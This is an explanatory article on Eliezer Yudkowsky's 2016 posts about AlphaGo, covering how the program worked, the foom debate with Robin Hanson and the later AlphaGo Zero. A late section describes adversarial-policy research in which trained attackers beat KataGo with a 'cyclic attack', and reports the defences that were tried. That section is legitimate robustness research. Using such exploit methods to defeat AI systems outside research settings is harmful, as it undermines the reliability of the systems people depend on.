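# Yudkowsky's 2016 commentary on AlphaGo and the speed of AI progress

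## AlphaGo's matches and the debate they entered

AlphaGo is a program built by DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, to play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional player on the full-sized board without a handicap, which many researchers had thought was about a decade away. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history.

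The matches also became part of a broader debate about AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing about it since 2008. In Facebook posts in January and March 2016, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a sign that AI ability can rise in sudden jumps, and Hanson disagreed. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued with Yudkowsky about the same question in 2021.

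### Why Go was harder than chess

A computer could play chess or Go perfectly by following every sequence of legal moves to the end of the game. The number of sequences is roughly b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. This gives about 10^124 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go. No computer can search that many sequences for either game, so size alone doesn't explain why computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 but took almost twenty more years to beat a top Go professional.

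Judging a position was the bigger problem. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a formula, for which counting the pieces is a decent start. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a handcrafted formula of this kind. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear until much later in the game. Nobody managed to write a good scoring formula for Go, and without one, faster computers were little help. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processor power did almost nothing for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs were using it to look further ahead.

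Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, made it possible to score a position without a formula. The program plays many quick, partly random games from that position to the end and counts the wins. It then spends more of its time on the moves that have done well so far. The strongest Go programs of the following decade, including AlphaGo, all used this method.

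### Ranks, stones and Elo

Go beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan grades come next, rising from 1 to 7, or to 9 on some online servers. Each amateur grade is worth about one extra stone on the board at the start, so a game in which a 3 dan gives a 1 dan two stones should be even. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. computer-go.info counts a professional dan as a third of a stone and places a 1 dan professional level with an amateur of 6⅓ dan. By that measure, the whole professional scale spans less than three stones.

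Elo ratings do the same job with numbers. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player rated 230 points above an opponent should win about 79% of their games, since 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)) ≈ 0.79. Silver and colleagues treat 230 points as roughly one amateur dan. Doubling the gap to 460 points raises the chance of winning to about 93%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, and ratings from separate lists are hard to compare.

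Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs were still well short of top professionals. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three Taiwanese trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap and won two of the three games, which is equivalent to about 6 kyu according to computer-go.info. Monte Carlo tree search raised programs to the dan grades by 2009. On KGS, a popular Go server, a program named Zen reached 5 dan in 2011, and Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, reached 6 dan in 2014, the level of a very strong amateur. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a famous master based in Japan, beat Crazy Stone while giving it a three-stone handicap but lost to another program, DolBaram, while giving it four stones.

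This record is a somewhat imprecise measure of progress because the hardware varied widely. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips in its first match.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind added two deep neural networks to tree search. Training adjusts the internal numbers of these large mathematical functions until their outputs fit the data. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network estimates who will win.

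The policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from games between 6 to 9 dan players on the KGS Go server. Its choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then had the network play against older copies of itself and adjusted it toward the moves that led to wins. The new version won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated humans. Without any lookahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2 dan program that simulated 100,000 games for every move.

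The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same final result, so a network trained on whole human games memorised them. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play, and training on these made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

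During a match AlphaGo combined the two networks in a tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of possible continuations, choosing the move with the highest value of Q + u at each step. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with P = 0.4, P/(1 + N) starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.1 after three visits, so the search keeps choosing the move only if its results are good.

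When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position with the value network and again by playing one fast game to the end with a cruder move-picker. It averages the two scores and uses the result to update Q for every move along the simulation's path. After many simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because human choices spread over several promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network was still useful because its games supplied the data for the value network.

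Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament at five seconds a move, which shows how much each part of AlphaGo contributed. The best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, were rated 1,929 and 1,888 Elo. AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890, about four amateur dan above Crazy Stone, and won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. Its rating was 2,416 without the value network and 2,077 without the policy network, so either network was enough to pass Crazy Stone. Without both, it fell to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware added less than the networks did. Spreading the full program over many machines raised its rating from 2,890 to 3,140.

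### The matches

Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and three-time European champion, played ten games against AlphaGo in London on 5–9 October 2015. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0 and the five faster, informal games 3–2. Fan Hui had chosen the time controls, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, so people quote the score as 5–0. AlphaGo's two informal losses suggest that a lower-ranked professional could still beat it in fast games.

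DeepMind kept the result quiet until it announced the match and the paper together on 27 January 2016. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions from AI researchers. Francesca Rossi of IBM said the field had not expected this so soon. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, noted that Fan Hui was considerably weaker than the best players in Asia, but that Fan had not won a game in the match. Russell would not predict with confidence that humans would stay ahead for long. Lee Sedol, a 9 dan professional with 18 international titles, was due to play AlphaGo in March and expected to win in a landslide.

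AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, Lee won the fourth on 13 March, and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five games ended in resignation.

Some of AlphaGo's moves looked like errors to professional commentators, partly because the program maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. A human expert who sees it give up points can easily mistake this for careless play. In the second game, commentators took move 167 for a blunder, but AlphaGo went on to win.

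AlphaGo also changed between the October match in London and the March match in Seoul. DeepMind made the networks larger, trained them for longer, and trained the value network on games played by the full program, including its search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind later rated the two versions 595 points apart, which implies that the March version would beat the October one about 97% of the time. That is a lot of improvement for five months, and it means the January news and the March news were evidence about two different programs.

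A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. That May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0.

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, on 18 October of that year. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe its training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They began with random play and a single network that both proposed moves and estimated the winner. Tree search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so they trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of each self-play game. The improved network then made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

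After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips to the older version's 48. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 Elo points, and switching to a newer type of network, which other researchers had developed for image recognition, added over 600. A larger version trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Yudkowsky wrote a separate piece about AlphaGo Zero that October, which later discussions often conflate with the 2016 posts.

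| Version | Main result | Date of result | Elo in DeepMind's 2017 tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against top professionals online | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | published October 2017 | 5,185 |

These ratings come from games between programs at five seconds a move. They are reasonably reliable for comparing the versions with each other, but much less so for comparing them with people.

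### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the long series of blog posts in which the two argued, in late 2008, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They called this "foom". The more common term is a fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff was likely. He expected that a few deep insights could be enough, and that the project that found them could pull far ahead of the rest of the world (a local capability gain). His main reason was recursion, meaning that an AI that is good at designing AI can use each improvement to help find the next. He saw a precedent in human brains, which had let one species surpass all the others.

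Hanson asked what made this more believable than UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps improving its own tool-making tools in private until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system, explicitly aiming to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of the team's funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and he expected AI to advance the same way, through many modest gains spread over many firms. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of the things that let one competitor outrun the rest, such as how far quality depends on a few crucial choices and how easily rivals can copy each other, and added recursion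 to it. But they disagreed about how those factors would turn out for AI, and in 2008 they had little besides historical analogies to test their guesses against.

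## What Yudkowsky's posts claimed

### The January post

Yudkowsky wrote the first post on 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. People sometimes asked him what would be a sign that little time remained before very powerful AI arrived. He wrote that AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars. He added that he had already said in private conversations that a neural network playing Go sharply above trend would be a warning sign. Outsiders can't check those conversations.

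He gave no reason for leaving out robotic cars, but the contrast with Deep Blue follows from the rest of the post. Chess-style methods don't get far in Go, and people learn the game largely by intuition. Yudkowsky thought they could do this because what the brain learns from some cases carries over well to new ones. AlphaGo's networks seemed to do something similar, since they played at the level of the older tree search programs without any lookahead. He also pointed to an earlier program that had used a single design to learn many old computer games.

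He inferred from this that "Human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that existing algorithms were touching on its foundations. He was alarmed because, if the methods of 2016 could already match a skill that people acquire by intuition, general intelligence might be easier to build than most researchers assumed. He wasn't claiming that deep learning in particular would lead all the way to human-level AI.

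That last step is a big one, because AlphaGo's networks generalised to Go positions they had never seen, which is much less than generalising from Go to another task. The program that learned many games is better evidence, but it shows that engineers can train one design on many games, not that skill at one game carries over to the next. Yudkowsky hedged here, writing only that the results "may indicate" algorithms that generalise the way the human brain does.

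He was more definite about the trend. He wrote that AlphaGo was a break "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go", and he attributed this observation to DeepMind's researchers. In the abstract of their paper, however, they called the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes what people expected rather than a trend. Measuring a trend requires plotting the strength of programs by year and extending the line to see when it reaches professional level. Experts' expectations can be well off that line if they never drew it, or if they thought it would flatten. Coulom, for instance, guessed in 2014 that a program would need "maybe ten years" to win without a handicap, and added that he didn't like to make predictions.

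Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo to argue against the view that progress always stays on a smooth exponential trend. Refuting that view requires a break in the measured trend, not just surprised experts. Even on a single machine, AlphaGo was about four amateur dan stronger than its rivals. DeepMind's abstract did not express that lead in years of earlier progress, and the size of the jump was soon disputed.

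Yudkowsky also said that a similar jump in machine programming ability could be the next sign. It wouldn't have to reach human level, but it would have to include things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI. AI has since become very good at programming, and whether it did so in a jump matters for the later argument with Christiano.

### Five months from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

Yudkowsky wrote the second post after AlphaGo had won game 2 against Lee, and posted it on Facebook while the program was winning game 3. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, republished it on 15 March as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), with notes he had added after game 4. The post lists eleven ideas from AI theory that he thought AlphaGo illustrated, three of which concern the speed of progress.

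One of Yudkowsky's claims was that AI progress can suddenly accelerate. AlphaGo had gone from beating Fan Hui to beating Lee Sedol in only five months. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that it had taken five months to go from one person on Mars to an overpopulated planet.

Yudkowsky argued that AI progress comes in jumps because big insights drive it. He said the jumps get bigger as hardware improves, because each new insight can immediately use more computing power. He expected the same thing to happen later with a more general algorithm. A company would get an exciting result, put more research effort and computing power into it, and have something much more important five months later. This didn't require AI to improve itself, although self-improvement had been his main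 reason in 2008 for expecting a fast takeoff.

DeepMind's ratings do show a fast gain over those months. The 595 Elo points between the two versions equal about 2.6 amateur dan, while the best programs on the KGS server had earlier taken three years to gain one dan. The two scales don't match exactly, but the difference in speed is too large to be explained by the mismatch.

Still, the five months began after the breakthrough, so they show how quickly a rich company could improve a method that already worked, but not how far the method itself was ahead of the trend. Testing the claim that jumps get bigger as AI advances would require comparing a series of jumps, and AlphaGo is one case.

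### One company ahead of the rest

Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo supported his side of the 2008 debate. Hanson had expected progress to come from many firms that traded modules and shared small improvements. When Yudkowsky pointed out that AI companies weren't trading modules, Hanson answered that AI was still terrible and that they would start to as it got better. Yudkowsky wrote that by 2016 DeepMind's AI was less terrible, but companies still weren't trading modules.

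He argued roughly that if AI progress depended on many specialised parts, a newcomer to Go would have had to buy or copy them from the firms that already sold Go programs. As far as he knew, DeepMind had worked with none of those firms and had used very few of the refinements in the best existing programs. It reused Monte Carlo tree search but mostly started over on the details. He concluded that one big insight had been enough to surpass everyone else's accumulated work, even though DeepMind had published its October design.

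He saw the same pattern in DeepMind's Atari program, which learned dozens of video games from screen pixels without specialists in each game. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, was already talking about training a Go program without human games. DeepMind did this the following year with AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo was only partly independent, since it relied on tree search, the games of strong human players, and years of public research into neural networks. Hanson gave his own answer soon afterwards, and it depended on how much people can learn from a Go program about AI in general.

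DeepMind's lead in Go didn't last long either. By 2019 the open-source program KataGo had beaten ELF OpenGo, another open-source program, after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). A single company did jump far ahead, as Yudkowsky said, but within about three years others also had programs that could beat the best humans. DeepMind had published its methods, though, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a secretive company could have kept its lead.

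### The narrow human band

The boldest of the three claims was that AI passes through human-level skill very quickly. "AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than you," Yudkowsky wrote. He thought human ability spans a small part of the possible range, and that nothing about that part would slow an improving program down. He expected AI to cross it even faster as the technology advanced and as the "hardware overhang" grew, meaning the computing power already available when someone finds a better way to use it. As an example, he wrote that AIs had been about as good as the best human Go players for "a week in late January".

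He argued from this that one side should win the Lee match easily. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo seemed just barely good enough. If programs spend only a short time near the level of the best humans, a date picked in advance probably won't fall within it. Early in the first game, he had tweeted that the most surprising result would be "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five".

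The wording is confusing, but he must have meant the number of games won, not the margin of victory. A margin of "three games" would describe a 4–1 score, but a margin of "four" is impossible in a five-game match, where the margin can only be one, three or five. So 3–2 was the score that would have surprised him most, and the actual 4–1 was one of the results he expected.

A correct guess of this kind is weak evidence, because a 4–1 score is only about twice as likely in a lopsided match as in an even one. If AlphaGo had a 90% chance of winning each game, independently of the others, it would win 4–1 about 33% of the time, and the match would end 3–2 one way or the other only 8% of the time. If AlphaGo and Lee had been exactly equal, AlphaGo would still have won 4–1 about 16% of the time. DeepMind also knew how strong the program was when it chose the date and announced the match in January,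 and presumably wouldn't have issued the challenge if it had expected to lose badly.

The history of computer Go is a better test, but the answer depends heavily on what "human level" means. Programs were already better than many amateurs in 1997 but didn't pass the best professionals until 2016, so they spent almost twenty years within the range of human players.

AlphaGo passed through the top of that range much faster. It went from losing informal games against Fan Hui to winning 60–0 against top professionals in fifteen months, which is quick but still much longer than a week. This was partly because the range of professional strength is so narrow. AlphaGo improved by nearly that whole range between October and March. So the claim holds up well for the gap between a weak professional and a champion, but badly for the gap between an ordinary club player and a champion.

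### Why good moves looked like mistakes

The rest of the March post is about how a superhuman program's play looks to people. Strong professionals thought that Lee was doing well in the first two games and that the advantage shifted to AlphaGo late. Yudkowsky suspected that they had misread the board and that Lee's chances had been slowly shrinking throughout. Since AlphaGo ignores the margin of victory, a game it is winning can look even.

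Something like this did happen during the early games. DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning. In one game they were confident of victory about half an hour before Lee resigned, while the commentator Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional, still called the game very close.

Yudkowsky called play at this level "instrumentally efficient". A player is efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer can't pick out any move that is predictably worse than an alternative, even if the moves aren't perfect. He compared this to share prices, which are often wrong in hindsight, though an ordinary investor can't predict whether they will rise or fall. If an expert prefers move X and an efficient program plays Y, the right conclusion is that the expert misjudged X or Y.

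He added that people may fail to see why a move is good even after the program has played it. He compared them to someone from the 11th century who sees a diagram of an air conditioner and can't tell that it cools a house, because they don't know the physics. He expected this problem to be worse outside Go, in domains where nobody knows all the rules.

All of this depended on whether AlphaGo had really been in control of the first three games, which Yudkowsky wrote that people would know for sure in a few years. He had no such doubts about chess, since programs there had been far better than human players for years.

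### Game 4 and "superhuman with bugs"

In the game it lost, AlphaGo did not anticipate Lee's 78th move, which commentators called brilliant, and it made an error soon afterwards, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on chess evaluation by language models. Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016).

Yudkowsky had just mocked the idea of humans spotting AlphaGo's mistakes. He added a note at the top of the post saying that game 4 had "at least partially invalidated" what he had written. He and others had been surprised, and they didn't yet know whether the cause was a deep flaw or a superficial bug. He also allowed that the close-looking games might be a quirk of Monte Carlo search rather than a sign of hidden strength.

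In a second note at the end, he guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He admitted that his institute hadn't thought much about this kind of AI, which he believed could only arise if an AI did little or nothing to improve itself.

He also proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the period in which a program is superhuman in some ways but still has flaws that a person can learn to understand and sometimes exploit to win. He wrote that this window "may be generally wider than I thought". This admission affects his claim about speed as well as the one about mistakes, because if people can keep beating a program for years after it has become stronger than them overall, then AI doesn't go from clearly worse to unbeatable in a single quick step.

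### Attacks on later Go programs

The later programs he was waiting for had bugs. In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

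Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo used no search. The team then blocked the trick and trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It found what they call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

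The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is roughly the number of lines of play KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker is otherwise so weak at Go that it loses to human amateurs.

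People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

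KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

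| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
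| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Retrained KataGo | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New transformer program | different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine-round defence 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. The defences also worked well against attacks the program had already encountered, but a slightly different ring, which looks like the same trick to a person, still beat it. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack with no ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

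*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mixture of the two network types cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. The test used 24 games from the original attack, however, and defences work best against known attacks. The newest KataGo networks may be harder to beat this way. KataGo's training site added a very strong one in April 2026, almost two years after the latest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

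These results are strong evidence against treating superhuman Go programs as instrumentally efficient. KataGo's blunders in cyclic positions are obvious to amateurs, so an observer can be right to call one of its moves a mistake. "Superhuman with bugs" was the better description, and the Kasparov Window in Go was still open in 2024, eight years after Lee's win. Yudkowsky's original advice still holds for ordinary games. People used KataGo for years without finding these flaws, and it took another program to uncover them.

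A match in July 2026 tested how far ahead KataGo is in something closer to normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, which the organisers gave him because people can no longer compete with it on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. The two stones were worth about 17 points at the start. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, avoiding fights and protecting his lead, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026).

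In March 2016 Yudkowsky speculated that AlphaGo might beat Lee even if Lee had a one-stone handicap. Ten years later, a much stronger program playing under a tight time limit lost narrowly after giving its opponent two stones. An advantage of that size is overwhelming in an even game, but it's small compared with the thirty-odd stones that separate a beginner from a champion. It may also be close to the largest advantage over a top professional that Go allows. Go players have an old saying that a top professional would need only about three stones against God.

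## Replies from Robin Hanson and Miles Brundage

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Facebook about the March post, and Hanson then explained his position on his blog. He accepted that a small team might have made a big jump in Go but didn't think this was unusual. Before the Lee match, Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI policy and forecasting, had questioned the size of the jump, arguing that DeepMind had put far more hardware and people into Go than anyone before it.

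### Products and economies

Hanson began with ordinary businesses, which he said can often improve a product with a small team that works in secret and shares little with competitors. The gains are lumpy, meaning the same effort can yield a lot or very little, and a single idea sometimes makes a product much better. But large gains are rare, and most of the value comes from many small improvements, which people usually find through detailed practice rather than targeted research or abstract theory.

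Nations grow much more steadily, because their growth combines the work of many teams. If one of an economy's 100 equally important products doubles in quality and the rest stay the same, average quality rises by only 1%. Nations also depend more on sharing. A firm can do well with a secretive team, but Hanson thought a big nation would hurt itself badly if it stopped exchanging ideas with others.

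Hanson thought software followed the same pattern. Large teams build broad software such as operating systems, and any one innovation makes less difference to its overall performance. He described general AI as software with nearly human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, which gives it a scope like a nation's, while a Go program's scope is like a typical software product's. A sudden gain by one small team was therefore roughly what he would expect in Go, and it gave him no reason to expect the same in general AI.

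This argument fails if one innovation improves most of the 100 products at once, as Hanson recognised. He said that people who expect a local foom must believe that small teams can find AI innovations far more general, and far lumpier, than past experience with software suggests. He saw no sign of this, but said he would be persuaded by a formal dataset of software projects and innovations in which some group of AI programs clearly stood out for economic scope, generality and lumpy gains. With those statistics, people could estimate the chance of a single team ending up with a large share of the world's AI capability. He thought the chance was above zero but that the idea got too much attention.

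A reader of Hanson's post gave an example of what such a dataset might record. Arimaa is a board game designed to be hard for computers, and a program had recently beaten its best human players. In the last year of work, the developer had raised the program's rating by about 400 Elo points. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and the rest were small. Single components mattered much more in AlphaGo. In DeepMind's tests, removing the value network lowered its rating by 474 points, and removing the policy network lowered it by 813.

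Two games can't show which pattern is typical, so Hanson had good reason to ask for more data. But his test is hard for Yudkowsky to meet, because a dataset can only contain past innovations, and Yudkowsky was worried about one that would be unlike them.

### AlphaGo Zero and the lost bet

Yudkowsky (2017) returned to the argument in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* on 20 October 2017, two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. As he remembered it, Hanson had doubted that "architecture", the basic design of a mind or program, mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge of each subject. Yudkowsky had pointed out that humans seemed to have a much better architecture than chimpanzees. Hanson had replied that this looked like a one-time gain from being able to pass on culture.

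Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. Go players had built up knowledge over centuries, including joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. DeepMind discarded all of it, and the program became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky argued that this shouldn't have been possible if the need for accumulated human knowledge prevents AI from advancing quickly.

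He also saw a single lab pulling ahead again. He guessed that others couldn't easily copy AlphaGo Zero because Google had chips that weren't generally available, or because DeepMind was unusually good at using published ideas such as ResNets, or both. But researchers outside DeepMind developed ResNets, the newer type of network in AlphaGo Zero, so one of the program's biggest gains depended on the kind of sharing that Hanson expected.

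Yudkowsky also pointed to how quickly Go programs had improved. In about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind had largely stopped bothering with the game. This happened without the self-improvement at the centre of his 2008 argument, since people had designed AlphaGo Zero's network and its training method. He concluded that something resembling a foom didn't require self-improvement. However, those two years cover only the top of the human range of skill.

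Yudkowsky expected critics to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He answered that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. He allowed that Hanson might now say that the rest of the world contains facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast AI. In that case, he wanted people to write this down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

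The objection is stronger than it seems from this answer. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second during three days of training, and it learned the result of each one immediately. An AI learning to develop drugs would have to wait for experiments, because thinking faster wouldn't make the cells grow faster.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He said this was because reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said much the same about AI progress from 2015 to 2020, and added that this "sure is a case of me being wrong".

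He didn't give the terms of the bet in the 2017 post. In 2021 he recalled that some forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had bet on their side. So he seems to have called AlphaGo a warning sign in January 2016 and then bet on Lee. This is consistent with his tweet during the first game, in which he predicted a lopsided match without saying who would win.

Losing the bet doesn't refute Yudkowsky's general view, because he expected slower progress than occurred. But it does mean he didn't correctly predict AlphaGo's result. The result could still count in his favour if Hanson's view had made it even less likely. That's hard to judge, because Hanson was arguing about broad systems and gave no odds for a game.

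### Hanson's rejoinder

Hanson replied that the real question was how fast one AI system could grow compared with the rest of the world, across tasks as varied as those in the world economy. AI had often advanced quickly in narrow fields, but he thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates, which now looks far too long.

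Hanson put AlphaGo Zero in a long line of simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, predicts better than people do in many areas and requires little more than matrix algebra. He praised DeepMind for adding to these tools, but he doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last one needed, or even close to it.

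Hanson also clarified that he agreed architecture can matter a lot within a simple tool. But he said people solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is usually the main difficulty. In such systems, he thought, the overall design matters less than the many details. One team could foom by finding the last tool only if a few simple tools, combined in fairly obvious ways, were enough for nearly every job in the economy. Hanson thought they wouldn't be, though he admitted that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

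A reader complained that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Hanson answered that he saw it as the difference between knowing N simple general tools and knowing N+1. He did not address the part of the complaint about simplicity: DeepMind had also made its program simpler, and the simpler program played better. If this kept happening in broader systems, Hanson's view would be hard to defend. Another reader proposed checking long-run data for whether AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex.

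Later developments supported Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of predictions that the two made between 2008 and 2013, says Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts by hand. Hanson had thought it was promising, but modern language models don't use it. The review says Hanson was right that an improvement made in one AI project can help many others, because most of the field settled on one type of network, the transformer. It also says he was right about the importance of computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter much less than better algorithms. The transformer is a fairly simple tool that went much further than Hanson had suggested such a tool would, but it spread across the industry instead of staying with the team that found it.

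Hanson was still asking for examples of big, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved a system when AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, later interviewed him for *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would particularly influence him. Yudkowsky had used the same comparison against him in their debate.

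### How much of the jump was hardware

Brundage wrote his analysis between the Fan Hui and Lee matches. He called AlphaGo an impressive achievement, but he thought it should seem at least slightly less sudden once people considered everything DeepMind had put into it.

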